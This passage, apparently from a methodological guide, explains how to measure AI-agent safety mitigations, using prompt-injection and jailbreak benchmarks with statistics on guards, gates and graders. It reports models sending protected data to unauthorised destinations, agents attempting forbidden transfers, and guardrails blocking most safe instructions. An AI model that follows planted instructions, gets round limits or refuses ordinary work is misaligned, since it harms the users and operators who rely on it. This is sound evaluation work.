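A mitigation can only prevent harm that would occur without it. If attacks succeed in 3% of cases without the mitigation, it can lower that rate by at most 3 percentage points. Statisticians call this a floor effect. Model B is the extreme case because it had no unapproved payments to prevent.

Zhang and colleagues sent a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, 100 harmful requests as text and 100 as pictures of the same text. Without a guard, only 3% of the text attacks and 6% of the picture attacks succeeded, which left little room to measure a reduction. Two of the guards they tested read only text, so they could not detect the requests in the pictures and blocked none of the 100. The success rate of the picture attacks was nevertheless 4% with each of these guards, two points lower than without one, so a table of results would make them appear to help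 slightly.

Another model, Pixtral-12B, answered most of the picture requests, which made the difference between guards easy to see.

| Guard on Pixtral-12B, requests sent as pictures | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Text-only guards | 59% and 61% |
| Guard that also reads images | 2% |

The text-only guards serve as a sham mitigation here because they are real guards that receive nothing to judge. Their results stay within one point of the baseline, so the presence of a guard alone can't easily explain the 58-point drop.

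A team that finds a floor can test a more vulnerable model or use stronger attacks. It can also report what the guard blocked instead of the ASR, as Zhang and colleagues did for Qwen. Dropping the scenarios that the agent already handles would make the measured effect larger, but it would bring back the selection problem in REDAgentBench and remove scenarios in which the mitigation might do damage.

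### Treatments that never reached the agent

An effect of zero can mean that a mitigation doesn't work or that nobody switched it on. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas audited their own earlier experiment, in which four small open models used simulated tools with clean or poisoned descriptions. The records gave each run a defence label, but in 168 groups of runs that differed only in that label, the prompts, outputs and actions were identical. Because the label existed only in the records, comparing "defended" with "undefended" runs would have given an effect of exactly zero every time.

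A planned collection of attack texts had not reached the models either. The records listed 234 entries, but each text's hash field was empty, and the software had passed no retrieved content to the models. Hashes of the delivered text confirm that the poisoned tool descriptions did reach them.

Testers can catch this by comparing what the model received in the two arms. For a prompt warning, the first requests should differ only by the text of the warning. A payment rule doesn't appear in the prompt, so testers need its log to confirm that it checked every payment call in the arm with the rule and none in the other. They can also check the arm without the mitigation, because a rule left on by accident makes both arms equally safe.

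### Scores that depend on the arm's label

Ahmed and Abbas found a worse fault in the grader. It received a flag marking whether a run belonged to a poisoned condition, and it could report a successful attack only if the flag was set. When the flag was set, it counted any use of two tools as a successful attack, even if the user's task required both, but it counted the same behaviour as harmless in other runs. Their first results therefore showed successful attacks only with poisoned tool descriptions, which looked like a clean effect.

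Ahmed and Abbas call this treatment leakage, because information about the treatment leaks into the outcome. They wrote a new grader that looks only at what the agent did and what it was allowed to do. Of 70 requests that the old grader had labelled as successful or attempted attacks, 58 turned out to be authorised work, completed correctly. None still counted as a successful attack. In a separate, more serious category, three cases held up in which a model sent protected data to an unauthorised destination. All three involved poisoned descriptions. One further case involved an unauthorised message. All four cases came from the same model, so they show that such behaviour is possible but are little evidence of how often it occurs.

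The test for leakage is simple. Let B be the recorded behaviour in a run, T the label of its arm, and f the scorer. For any two labels T₀ and T₁, the verdict must stay the same:

f(B, T₀) = f(B, T₁)

Testers keep the stored behaviour, swap the labels and score the runs again. With the old grader, removing the flag alone changed 31 verdicts. The project's software tests had all passed, because one of them contained the same mistake as the grader. The swap can miss a leak if an earlier program has already turned the label into another field that looks like behaviour, because swapping the label at the scorer then changes nothing. The automatic checker that Ahmed and Abbas built misses a planted case of this kind.

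A judge model needs blinding for the same reason. In *Boiling the Frog*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) give their judge the file before and after the agent's edit, a description of the unsafe state and a scoring guide, but not the agent's reply or the name of the model. With a payment rule, full blinding is difficult if the judge reads transcripts, because a refusal message reveals which arm the run belongs to. Scoring the final state instead avoids this problem.

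Text can also reveal to the agent that it is being tested. If an invoice file were called "injection_test_7", the agent might behave more carefully in both arms, which would lower the baseline and hide some of the effect. A prompt warning that sounds like part of a safety test could make the mitigation look better than it would be in real use. Bisconti and colleagues don't mention safety evaluation in the system prompt for this sort of reason, and their agent sees only what looks like office work.

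### Benign counterparts

Benign counterparts are scenarios that resemble the attacks but contain nothing harmful, so they expose a mitigation that blocks everything. For the invoice agent, these would be the same invoices without the planted instruction. Some should also keep features that a crude filter might block, such as a genuine change of bank by a supplier whose new account is on the approved list.

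Boiling the Frog tests office agents with a series of ordinary requests that leads to a harmful one, such as removing human approval from a software-release policy. Of its 157 series, 22 are entirely benign but use the same kinds of files as the others. Bisconti and colleagues count only five rejections in 1,020 benign rows across nine models, so blanket refusal can't explain why some models had lower attack success rates than others.

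Counting refusals is not enough, however, since an agent can leave work undone without refusing it. GPT-5.3 Codex had an ASR of 23.1% in the benchmark's own harness and 3.8% in the Codex harness. This would look like a large safety gain, but in the Codex harness the agent also rarely made the benign changes. Bisconti and colleagues capture this with a second score:

(benign success rate) × (share of benign requests with a file change − share of attacks with an unsafe change)

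The score is zero if the difference is negative. It fell from 68.5% to 0.6% when GPT-5.3 Codex moved to the Codex harness. The separate rates are easier to interpret than the product, but either would show that the agent with the low attack success rate did very little.

The difficulty of the benign cases also affects the result. Zhang and colleagues score a guard by subtracting the percentage of benign requests it blocks from the percentage of harmful requests it blocks, so a guard that blocks both at the same rate scores zero. The text guard WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful requests written as text. It scored 87 points with ordinary benign requests but only 22 with benign requests chosen to look suspicious, because it blocked about 78% of them. Llama Guard blocked fewer harmful requests, 81 of 100, but scored 71 points with the suspicious-looking benign requests. Which guard is better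 depends on how many harmless but suspicious-looking requests a company's users send.

Testing a guard on benign counterparts also shows why it misses attacks. Both text guards blocked none of the harmful pictures and none of the 200 benign ones, so their decision was the same whatever the picture contained. Without the benign pictures, the misses could have meant that the guards judged the harmful pictures badly.

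A false-alarm check in one setting can miss problems elsewhere. Rosenthal's gate did not intervene in any of 120 decisions under normal operating conditions. This result partly reflects a repair, because he had added a tiny numerical tolerance during the evaluation after the gate treated some correct starting states as violations. In a larger set of 250 simulations, the gate intervened 590 times, and Rosenthal attributes 534 of those interventions to operating targets that lay exactly on a safety limit. With such targets, even a well-behaved process could become impossible to operate.

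### Checking the ingredient that triggers a defence

Sometimes testers must add something to a scenario to activate a mitigation, and the addition may have its own effect. Zhang and colleagues studied ECSO, a defence for models that read images. They attached an unrelated image to text attacks to see how ECSO reacted to the mere presence of an image. If the attack success rate then fell, either the defence or the image could be responsible.

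They therefore attached the same decoy image to attacks on the undefended model. The ASR changed by −4 to +6 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. With 100 prompts per condition, this doesn't rule out an effect from the image, and it would be a poor basis for claiming that a defence helps by 5 points. Where ECSO had an effect under realistic conditions, it was 15 to 27 points, which is probably too large for the image to explain.

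Testers can run a similar check on benchmarks that score guard models by including a model far too small to understand the policy. That model should score about 0.5 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. A score of 0.8 would suggest that a model can find the answers from something superficial, such as the length of the harmful requests.

### Is an unprotected arm too dangerous, too costly or impossible?

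Switching off an agent's protection would be reckless in a live system, but a benchmark can use a simulated or isolated one. In *AgentRedBench* (2026), which attacks agents connected to business software, every attack targets simulated accounts. *Boiling the Frog* runs in containers without network access. This isolation is part of the test setup and stays on both with and without the mitigation. Testers should check it, especially before the unprotected runs, because agents reached real systems in the incidents described earlier. If the mitigation being tested is itself a sandbox, the test must run inside a second sandbox.

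This objection is stronger in drug trials, because a placebo can harm patients when an effective treatment exists. ICH E10 rules out placebo controls where withholding a known treatment would risk death or irreversible harm. Running the invoice agent without protection loses only dummy money.

A baseline requires extra runs, but often fewer than it seems. Testing one mitigation with its baseline takes 400 runs of the invoice benchmark instead of 200. Five mitigations can share a baseline if they all run in the same period, so testing all five takes 1,200 runs instead of 1,000.

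A recording of the agent without the rule can't always replace a run with it, even if we calculate afterwards which calls the rule would have refused. Ray (2026) explains in *What Can Be Enforced?* that once a guardrail blocks an action, the agent may do something it never did in the recording, so runs without the guardrail may not show how safe or useful the agent is with it. After a refusal, the invoice agent might pay the right supplier, try another account or give up, and the recording can't show which. Ray therefore supplements his theory with paired reruns in which the guardrail actually blocks actions.

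A company that uses a hosted model usually can't switch off the provider's safeguards, but it can leave them on in both arms and measure what its own rule adds. Drug trials do this when every patient gets the standard treatment and only some also get the new drug. The result answers the company's practical question, although it may change when the provider updates its safeguards. A researcher who wants to know what a mitigation does without a provider's safeguards can use an open-weight model, as Zhang and colleagues did to rule out hidden moderation by a vendor.

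### What a team can report without a baseline

A team that has only runs with the mitigation can still make a useful statement about the whole system, such as "With the rule on, the agent paid no unapproved account in 200 runs." It can't yet claim that "the rule reduced unapproved payments", because the first statement would be true of both models A and B, but the second only of model A. A baseline from another paper is a weak substitute for the team's own runs without the rule, given the drift that Zhang and colleagues measured.

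For some mitigations, the team can recover part of the missing arm from its own log. Suppose the agent doesn't know about the payment rule, and the rule lets approved payments through unchanged. The rule then has no effect on the run until it first refuses a payment, so without the rule that payment would have gone ahead. If model A's log shows refused payments to an attacker in nine of the 36 scenarios that passed, those nine would have failed without the rule. The one scenario that failed because the rule misread an account number would probably have passed. That gives 36 − 9 + 1 = 28 passes without the rule, the same number as in the table, although a real second arm would differ a little by chance.

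The method works only if the rule changes nothing before it refuses a call, and checking that requires an actual baseline. It doesn't work for a prompt warning or a filter that edits what the agent reads, because these can influence the agent from its first step and leave no refused calls to count.

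## How much of the measured safety came from the mitigation?

A comparison with an unprotected arm shows how large an effect is, but not what produced it. Suppose the company in the invented invoice example tries a guard model that reads every email before the agent does. An attack can then fail because the guard blocked the email, because the model ignored the planted instruction, or because the agent never paid anyone. All three lower the attack success rate (ASR) equally, even though the model would have ignored some instructions without the guard, and an agent that never pays anyone can't do the company's work.

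### Counting blocks and refusals separately

When a guarded chatbot refuses a harmful request, the refusal comes either from the guard or from the model behind it. Published refusal rates usually add the two together. Zhang and colleagues separate them with a simple fraction:

guard share = guard blocks / (guard blocks + model refusals)

The two counts can't overlap in their tests, because a blocked request never reaches the model. The guard returns a fixed refusal text that the testers know, so they can count blocks by exact match and use a judge model to count refusals among the remaining answers. Both counts come from stored answers, so a team can calculate the share for an old experiment without rerunning it.

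Zhang and colleagues put the text guard WildGuard in front of two open models and sent 100 harmful requests per condition. The share of refusals that came from the guard depended almost entirely on what the guard could read.

| What the guard could read | Guard blocks | Model refusals | Guard share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the request was in an image | 0 | all | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
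| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

Only the first two conditions can occur in a deployed system. In the third, the testers also gave the guard the plain version of the request, which an attacker wouldn't send along with the disguised one. Zhang and colleagues thought of this analysis after collecting the data, so they registered their predictions and tested them on 20 new conditions, where the predictions held.

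Test software makes the third condition an easy mistake to make. Each record in one widely used benchmark holds both the plain and the disguised request, without marking which is which. Zhang and colleagues also examined the code of four other test harnesses and found no published result that this problem had inflated, but testers should still check for it.

A system can have a high refusal rate even when its guard does nothing. When 100 requests arrived as images, one of the models refused 91 behind a text-only guard, but the model itself produced all of those refusals. Another system, with a guard that also reads images, refused all 100, and its guard produced 99 of those refusals. A company that bought the text-only guard because of the 91% refusal rate would lose its protection when it switched to a more compliant model.

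The formula needs an extra rule for agents with a gate between the model and its tools. In a single run, the gate can block a call and the model can then refuse to continue, so the run counts as both a block and a refusal. Testers could decide in advance to credit whichever came first.

### Why a share of refusals is not an effect

The guard share is the fraction of observed refusals that came from the guard, so it doesn't measure what would have happened without the guard. Zhang and colleagues measure that effect separately, by comparison with an arm that has no defence. WildGuard blocked all 100 plainly written requests to Qwen3-VL-8B, so its share was 100%. But only 3 of those requests had succeeded without a guard, so the guard lowered the ASR by just 3 percentage points.

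For the disguised requests, the two measures are closer but still differ.

| Model and disguise | Guard blocks (of 100) | ASR without guard | ASR with guard | Fall in ASR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, first disguise | 28 | 57% | 48% | 9 |
| InternVL3-8B, second disguise | 30 | 39% | 25% | 14 |
| Pixtral-12B, first disguise | 28 | 60% | 44% | 16 |
| Pixtral-12B, second disguise | 30 | 51% | 31% | 20 |

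The guard passes every request it doesn't block to the model unchanged. Apart from variation between runs, the fall in ASR therefore measures how many blocked requests would otherwise have succeeded. By this estimate, between a third and two-thirds of the blocks prevented harm. The rest stopped requests that the model would have refused or answered harmlessly.

When the same guard could read the plain request, it lowered the ASR by 38 to 59 points, roughly 2.5 to 6 times as much. ECSO, a defence that checks the model's answer and may write a new one, lowered the ASR by only 8 to 38 points when it could read the plain request. When it saw only what the attacker sent, it had no significant effect in any of four conditions.

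A mitigation can also have a large effect without blocking anything. SemanticSmooth rewords the request several times and picks an answer by majority vote. It cut the ASR on InternVL3-8B from 57% to 2% for the first disguise, with or without access to the plain request. Its protection comes from the rewording, so counting blocks would not measure it.

### Agents that stop acting

An attack on an agent can fail without any refusal, because the agent simply stops using its tools. As described above, this happened in 76 of the 110 attacks that a prompt warning stopped on Mistral-Nemo-12B. In Agent Security Bench (ASB), an attack can succeed only if the agent calls the attacker's tool, so the ASR is a product of two rates:

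ASR = (tool-action rate) × (ASR among acting cases)

Acting cases are those in which the agent calls at least one tool, and the tool-action rate is their share of all cases. The table applies the formula to three of the effects that Bounite and Iklassov attribute to a defence.

| Agent and defence | Tool-action rate | ASR among acting cases | ASR (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, prompt warning | 94.6% → 40.8% | 32.8% → 11.9% | 31.0% → 4.9% |
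| Qwen3.5-9B, delimiters | 80.8% → 44.2% | 24.5% → 26.0% | 19.8% → 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, delimiters | 50.2% → 82.5% | 19.4% → 33.6% | 9.7% → 27.7% |

Delimiters made Qwen3.5-9B look safer only because the agent acted in far fewer cases. When it did act, attacks succeeded about as often as before. On Qwen3-8B, delimiters made the agent act more often and made it more vulnerable when it acted. The attack success rate (ASR) alone would make delimiters look like a good defence on the first model and a bad one on the second, without showing why.

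For Mistral-Nemo-12B, both the tool-action rate and the ASR among acting cases fell, and how much each contributed to the drop in overall ASR depends on which is counted first. If only the tool-action rate had fallen, overall ASR would have dropped by 17.6 points, which leaves 8.5 points for the lower ASR among acting cases. If the ASR among acting cases is counted first, it accounts for 19.8 points and the lower tool-action rate for 6.4.

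A deeper problem with the ASR among acting cases is that the defence helps determine which cases those are. Suppose, in another invented version of the invoice test, that the agent acts on all 40 invoices and falls for the 20 most convincing attacks. Adding a warning makes it stop work on those 20 and changes nothing else. The ASR among acting cases falls from 50% to 0%, but the agent is no better at paying a supplier while ignoring an attacker. If the warning instead makes it stop work on the other 20 invoices, this ASR rises from 50% to 100%, even though no attack has become more dangerous.

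Testers can avoid part of this problem by comparing each case across both arms. In 34 of the 110 attacks stopped on Mistral-Nemo-12B, the defended agent still called a tool. These cases are better evidence that the warning helped the agent resist, though one tool call doesn't show that the agent finished the user's task.

That is why the report should also include task success. With the same warning, Llama-3.1-8B completed 17.0% of its user tasks, down from 50.5%, and Qwen3.5-9B completed 18.0%, down from 33.5%. Mistral-Nemo-12B, which had the largest drop in attack success rate, completed only 2.3% with or without the warning, so its task success could hardly fall.

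In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, a simulated household robot without a guardrail caused the intended harm in 47.7% of attacks. The RoboSafe guardrail reduced this to 5.8%, the lowest rate of any guardrail tested. But it also stopped 91% of safe instructions, and the share of safe tasks that the robot completed fell from 64.8% to 11.3%. Much of the reduction in harm may therefore come from blocking most instructions, whether or not they are harmful.

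### Attempted and completed violations

A gate that blocks every harmful call produces an attack success rate of zero even if the model attempts one in every run. The attempts still matter, because each could succeed if the agent found a route that the gate doesn't cover. This is another reason to log attempted payments in the invented invoice benchmark.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested two open models without an attacker. They gave the models a tool for bank transfers, with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting larger sums. One version of the simulated bank blocked forbidden transfers, and the other let them through and recorded them. On tasks that required some arithmetic first, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases in the blocking version and completed one in 41% of cases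 in the permissive version.

Yu and colleagues conclude that counting only completed violations understates the risk. That is true in general, but these two figures are weak evidence for it. Nothing stopped forbidden transfers in the permissive version, so attempts and completions should be about equal, and blocking can't explain the gap between them. A difference in denominators might explain it. The paper describes 50 cases per condition but gives a total of 100 for this comparison, and 41 violations would be 82% of 50 and 41% of 100, though that may be a coincidence.

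The agent may also have behaved differently in the two versions. When asked to move $2,000, it tried to send the whole sum at once in the blocking version but made two transfers of $1,000 in the permissive one. This is odd because the two versions should look identical to the agent until its first transfer.

A better design counts attempts and completions in the same runs, and defines an attempt in a way that doesn't depend on the gate. Yu and colleagues define attempts as blocked calls, which leaves out any violation the gate fails to detect. For example, a check on the size of each transfer would miss the two transfers of $1,000.

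### The same guardrails on different models

A mitigation's measured effect depends partly on the model it is used with. In *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), teams of five agents ran a simulated nuclear control room while an attacker sent them messages over up to ten turns. An attack succeeded if the plant lost a critical safety function, such as cooling. Adding a stack of ten guardrails lowered the attack success rate from 27.1% to 20.2% when the team ran on GPT-5.4-mini, but raised it from 36.4% to 38.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

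The overall figures combine four settings. In some of them, one of the five agents served as a safety adviser.

| Setting | Change in ASR with guardrails, GPT-5.4-mini (points) | Claude Haiku 4.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, adviser on | −16.7 | +9.8 |
| Normal operation, adviser off | −5.6 | −4.9 |
| Accident, adviser on | −11.1 | 0.0 |
| Accident, adviser off | +5.6 | +3.6 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the direction of the effect depends on the model and not on the configuration. The table doesn't support ruling out the configuration, because the direction also changes between settings for each model. The evidence for an increase on Claude Haiku 4.5 is also weak. If the sessions were independent, the standard error of its overall change would be about 4 points, roughly twice the change itself. The attacker also wrote new messages for each model, and each model ran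 with only one seed.

The adviser results suggest one way a model can alter a mitigation, because the adviser ran on the same model as the rest of the team. During normal operation with the guardrails on, adding the adviser cut the ASR from 20.8% to 1.4% for GPT-5.4-mini but raised it from 33.3% to 43.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the logs, the Claude adviser approved many impostors' requests that the GPT adviser vetoed.

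ASB's delimiter results are stronger evidence that a mitigation can help one model and harm another, because both models were tested on the same 400 cases. Delimiters lowered Qwen3.5-9B's ASR by more than 8 points and raised Qwen3-8B's by at least 18, and both changes passed Bounite and Iklassov's margin test. A company that replaces its model should therefore test the new one with and without the mitigation.

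### What happens after a block

Recordings of an unguarded agent can't show what it would do after a gate blocks a call. Ray demonstrates this with a small formal example. Two agents behave identically without a gate, so their recordings match, and a judge model rates their actions with the same accuracy. After a gate blocks the first action, one agent stops safely and the other proposes a new violation.

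Ray also ran 389 pairs of AgentDojo episodes, with a gate in one episode of each pair and no gate in the other. One gate used a judge model with 3 billion parameters, and the other used a judge with 7 billion. The last two columns come from a larger set of 949 episodes per condition, in which the unguarded agent completed 25.4% of its tasks.

| Gate | Attack succeeded only without the gate | Attack succeeded only with the gate | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
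|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-billion judge | 34 | 5 | 78% | 18.0% |
| 7-billion judge | 29 | 22 | 12% | 24.3% |

Ray interprets the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changed the agent's path. Blocking probably did so in some cases, but ordinary variation between runs can produce the same pattern. The second gate's 29 and 22 are close enough that a gate with no effect could have produced them. Rerunning the unguarded agent and comparing the runs would show how many outcomes change without any gate. The first gate's 34 and 5 are much harder to explain by chance, but the gate achieved that result by blocking most of what the agent tried to do.

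Some guardrails ask the agent for a new plan instead of ending the task. In the robot benchmark, one such guardrail, RoboGuard, lowered the rate of harm from 47.7% to 23.9%, or almost 24 points, but the benchmark recorded an intervention in only about 18% of attacks. Apart from chance, a guardrail that changes nothing until it intervenes can't prevent harm in more cases than it intervenes in. The benchmark may have recorded no intervention in some attacks where RoboGuard sent the plan back for revision, or the robot may have behaved differently for another reason. Any team that logs interventions can compare their rate with the fall in harm for its own mitigation.

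### Removing one gate at a time

Many mitigations combine several parts, and their total effect doesn't show which parts are worth keeping. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested four deterministic gates on an airline customer-service agent from tau2-bench. Before the agent changes a booking, each gate reads the database and blocks the change if it would break a particular policy. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 42.0% of runs with the gates and 29.6% without them. The gain was almost the same in a second experiment with different seeds.

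A removal test switches off one part of a bundle, leaves the others on and measures what changes. Reddy and colleagues did this for a larger bundle of five gates. They also compared each blocked change with a reference solution and counted the block as correct if the reference solution didn't make that change.

| Gate | Blocks | Correct blocks | Change in success rate when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
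| Eligibility for cancellation | 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy tickets | 18 | 83% | +6 |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 100% | +4 |

Success fell only when the cancellation gate was removed, and Reddy and colleagues credit this gate with almost all of the benefit. It probably does matter most, since it made nearly two-thirds of the correct blocks. But removing it lowered success by only 2, which is small if the gate explains almost all of a 12-percentage-point gain. The table also gives no units or confidence intervals. If the changes are in percentage points and based on 250 runs each, as in the main result, several of them could be due to chance.

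The baggage gate is easier to judge because 40 of its 42 blocks were wrong. The passenger gate made no wrong blocks, yet task success seemed to rise without it. If that rise is real, the agent may have responded badly to some blocks. A company might still keep the passenger gate, because preventing a forbidden change can matter more than finishing the task.

Removal tests can miss a useful gate when another gate blocks the same attack. Suppose the invented invoice agent has a list of approved accounts and a limit on payment size. An attacker requests a payment that is over the limit and goes to an unapproved account. If either rule is removed, the other still blocks the payment, so testing them one at a time would make each look unnecessary, even though removing both lets the payment through.

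Testing each gate alone, as well as removing each one in turn, would reveal the overlap between gates. With five gates, this takes 12 arms: one with no gates, one with all five, five with a single gate and five with one gate missing. Testing every combination would take 32 arms.

A log of blocks provides another check on the total effect. In the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24, where the gates blocked nothing, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%. The second rise was not statistically significant, but it gives an idea of how much results can change without help from the gates. Some of it may come from the grouping, because tasks in which the agent happened to avoid mistakes during the gated runs are counted among those without blocks.

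Testers can also be wrong about which part of a single mitigation produces the measured safety. To see why giving ECSO the plain request made it look so effective, Zhang and colleagues gave that request to one stage at a time. They had predicted that the stage that checks for harm would matter most, but giving it the plain request changed the ASR by at most 4 points. The stage that writes the new answer accounted for falls of 18 and 26 points in the two conditions with a large overall effect. The ASR fell because the model was answering the plain request, which was easier to refuse than the disguised one, and not because ECSO had become better at detecting attacks.

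Even a simple gate has two parts, the block and the message that explains it. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may recover partly because the message tells it which policy it was about to break. They didn't test this, but an arm with the same blocks and a generic refusal would separate the effect of the message from that of the block. An explanation doesn't always help. On one task, the agent kept running into the gate instead of finding a permitted solution, and it failed all five runs.

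## How should hard gates and scenario pass rates be counted and reported?

Every effect described so far is a difference between two counts, and a team can count the same runs in several ways. With the payment rule on, the invented invoice agent handles 36 of 40 scenarios correctly and never pays an unapproved account. A report could present that as a pass rate of 90%, an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%, or 200 runs without a violation. All three figures are correct, but a reader who saw only one could misjudge how well the agent works or how much the test proves.

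### What counts as one case

A rate needs a unit (the thing the team counts), a numerator and a denominator. For the invoice benchmark, the team could define them like this.

| Measure (invented example) | Unit | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario pass rate | Scenario | Scenarios with five correct runs | Scenarios with a verdict |
| Hard gate | Run | Runs that paid an unapproved account | Every run started, including repeated and dropped ones |
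| ASR | Attack scenario | Scenarios in which at least one run paid the attacker | Attack scenarios with a verdict |
| Inconclusive share | Run | Runs that measured nothing | Every run started |

An ASR can include runs in which no attack succeeded. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that deal with a simulated user as well as with tools and planted material. A run passes only if it meets every check, and every other run counts as a successful attack. Some checks require the agent to have done something, so leaving work unfinished can raise the ASR. By that definition, the invoice agent would have an ASR of 30% without the rule and 10% with it, instead of 22.5% and zero.

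Readers should also be able to work out the denominator of a pass rate from the test setup. The DUMA-Bench paper describes 35 tasks, 14 models and five runs of each task, which would make 2,450 runs per setting, but it reports 1,960. Some tasks or runs may have been left out for a good reason, but readers can't tell which ones from the totals.

Some evaluations count attack conditions rather than individual cases. Li and colleagues report that their control, PACE, had the lowest ASR in 62 of 79 "eligible" columns of results, each covering one attack condition, and tied for the lowest in another 14. A half-point lead counts as much as a forty-point lead. The figure ranks PACE against other defences, but a company can't tell from it how many attacks still get through.

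### Why an average can't make up for a violation

Suppose an agent pays 39 suppliers correctly and sends the fortieth payment, the largest, to a thief. Its average score is 97.5%. A scoring rule that lets correct payments offset a theft implicitly sets how many are needed to offset one, and usually nobody chose that number deliberately. A company that knows its costs could choose the number openly and calculate an expected loss. That might suit invoices better than a hard gate, since the sums are known. A hard gate makes more sense when the harm is irreversible or nobody can name an acceptable price for it.

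The team should write the gate before it tests the agent. If a run pays an account that the supplier closed last month, there are arguments for and against counting it as a violation, and a team that decides after seeing the run knows which answer lets the agent pass. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, goes further and requires the test to exist before the developers build the feature it guards. His system can propose changes to its own policy, so a fixed test also stops it from influencing the standard for judging those changes. A gate written early can still be too easy to pass, so Soni pairs the main safety rules with deliberately broken versions of the system that the check has to reject, much as the reckless script has to fail the invoice gate.

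A gate doesn't measure whether the agent does its job, and separate rates for completing tasks and avoiding violations don't show exactly how often it does both. If an agent completes 70% of its tasks and avoids violations in 70%, the share in which it does both could be anything from 40% to 70%. ST-WebAgentBench counts these tasks directly with a measure called Completion under Policy. Levy and colleagues found that this rate fell from 18.2% on tasks with one active policy to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while plain completion hardly changed.

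A small gap between the two rates doesn't by itself show that an agent is safe. Of the three agents Levy and colleagues tested, WebVoyager had the smallest gap, with 12.8% of tasks completed and 10.3% completed within policy. They attribute this to its seldom getting far enough for the policies to apply. A joint rate also can't replace the gate, because a task that earns no credit may be a harmless failure or a theft. The invoice agent's scenario pass rate is already a joint measure, and the company still needs to know that none of the four failures was a payment to an attacker.

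### Five correct runs out of five

With repeated runs, a team has to decide how many correct runs make a scenario a pass. A common measure is pass^k, the chance that k runs of the same scenario all succeed. If a scenario has n runs and c of them succeeded, the estimate is

pass^k = average over scenarios of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. The formula takes every possible group of k runs and finds the share in which all succeeded. With four successes in five runs and k = 2, that is 6 of 10 pairs, or 60%. Squaring the observed 80% would give 64%, which is too high on average because chance variation in the observed rate inflates its square. The similar-looking pass@k usually means the chance that *at least one* of k runs succeeds, so a report should spell out which it uses.

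In the invoice benchmark, a scenario passes only if all five runs are correct, so the scenario pass rate is pass^5. The single-run success rate with the rule could be between 90% and 98%, because each of the four failed scenarios could have had from zero to four correct runs.

Reddy and colleagues give all five values for the airline agent described above, which they ran five times on each of 50 tasks.

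| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without gates | 29.6% | 16.8% | 11.6% | 9.2% | 8.0% |
| With four gates | 42.0% | 33.2% | 29.4% | 27.2% | 26.0% |

If every task had the same 29.6% chance of success, only about 0.2% of them would succeed five times in a row. The actual figure is 8.0%, so the tasks differ a lot in difficulty. The five values are enough to work out how many tasks had each number of successes.

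| Successful runs out of five (calculated) | Tasks without gates | Tasks with gates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 19 |
| One to four | 25 | 18 |
| All five | 4 | 13 |

The gates mostly made the agent more reliable on tasks it already completed occasionally, and hardly helped with tasks it never completed. The size of their effect therefore depends on the counting rule. The share of tasks with at least one success rises by 4 points, the average success rate by 12.4 points, and the share with five successes by 18 points. A developer who chose the rule after seeing the results could report any of these figures.

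The right value of k depends on the use. A company that processes each invoice once should use k = 1 to estimate how many it will have to correct by hand. A larger k shows whether the agent can be trusted with a kind of invoice that arrives every week.

### How much can 40 scenarios tell us?

The company wants to know about future invoices as well as these 40. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a sample from a larger, unseen population, and the same idea works for scenarios. If the 40 scenarios are a random sample, the pass rate in the population is probably near 90%, and a confidence interval gives the range.

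The simplest formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small samples and rates near 0% or 100%. For 40 passes out of 40, it would give an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval avoids this:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.9, n = 40 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs from about 77% to 96%. Without the rule, 28 passes give an interval of 55% to 82%. The two intervals overlap, but that doesn't settle whether the rule helped, because they don't account for both arms using the same scenarios.

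For a hard gate with no violations, the useful figure is an upper bound. If the agent would violate the gate in a share p of scenarios, the chance of seeing n clean ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 40 scenarios with no failures, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 7.2%. An agent that pays an attacker in about one in 14 invoice scenarios would still have a 5% chance of passing all 40. For n scenarios with no failures, the bound is approximately 3/n.

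| Clean, independent scenarios | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 432 | 0.7% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

These bounds limit what published zero counts can show. Li and colleagues searched for attacks adjusted to PACE and reached none of 30 targets, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 9.5%. Soni reports that his system blocked 432 of 432 injection attacks, as evidence that injected instructions "never cause a real action". If the attacks are independent, the count supports a success rate below 0.7% for similar attacks, but it cannot establish "never". Soni separately checks all 291 reachable states in a simplified model of the system, but that result applies to the running software only to the extent that the model matches it.

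Testing a low cap on the violation rate takes many scenarios. To show that the agent violates the gate in fewer than one scenario in 1,000, the company would need 2,995 independent scenarios without a single violation. An agent with half the permitted rate would fail this test about 78% of the time. It takes less work to test a deterministic rule directly with many constructed calls, and to use full agent runs to find payment routes that the rule doesn't cover.

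### Two hundred runs are not 200 scenarios

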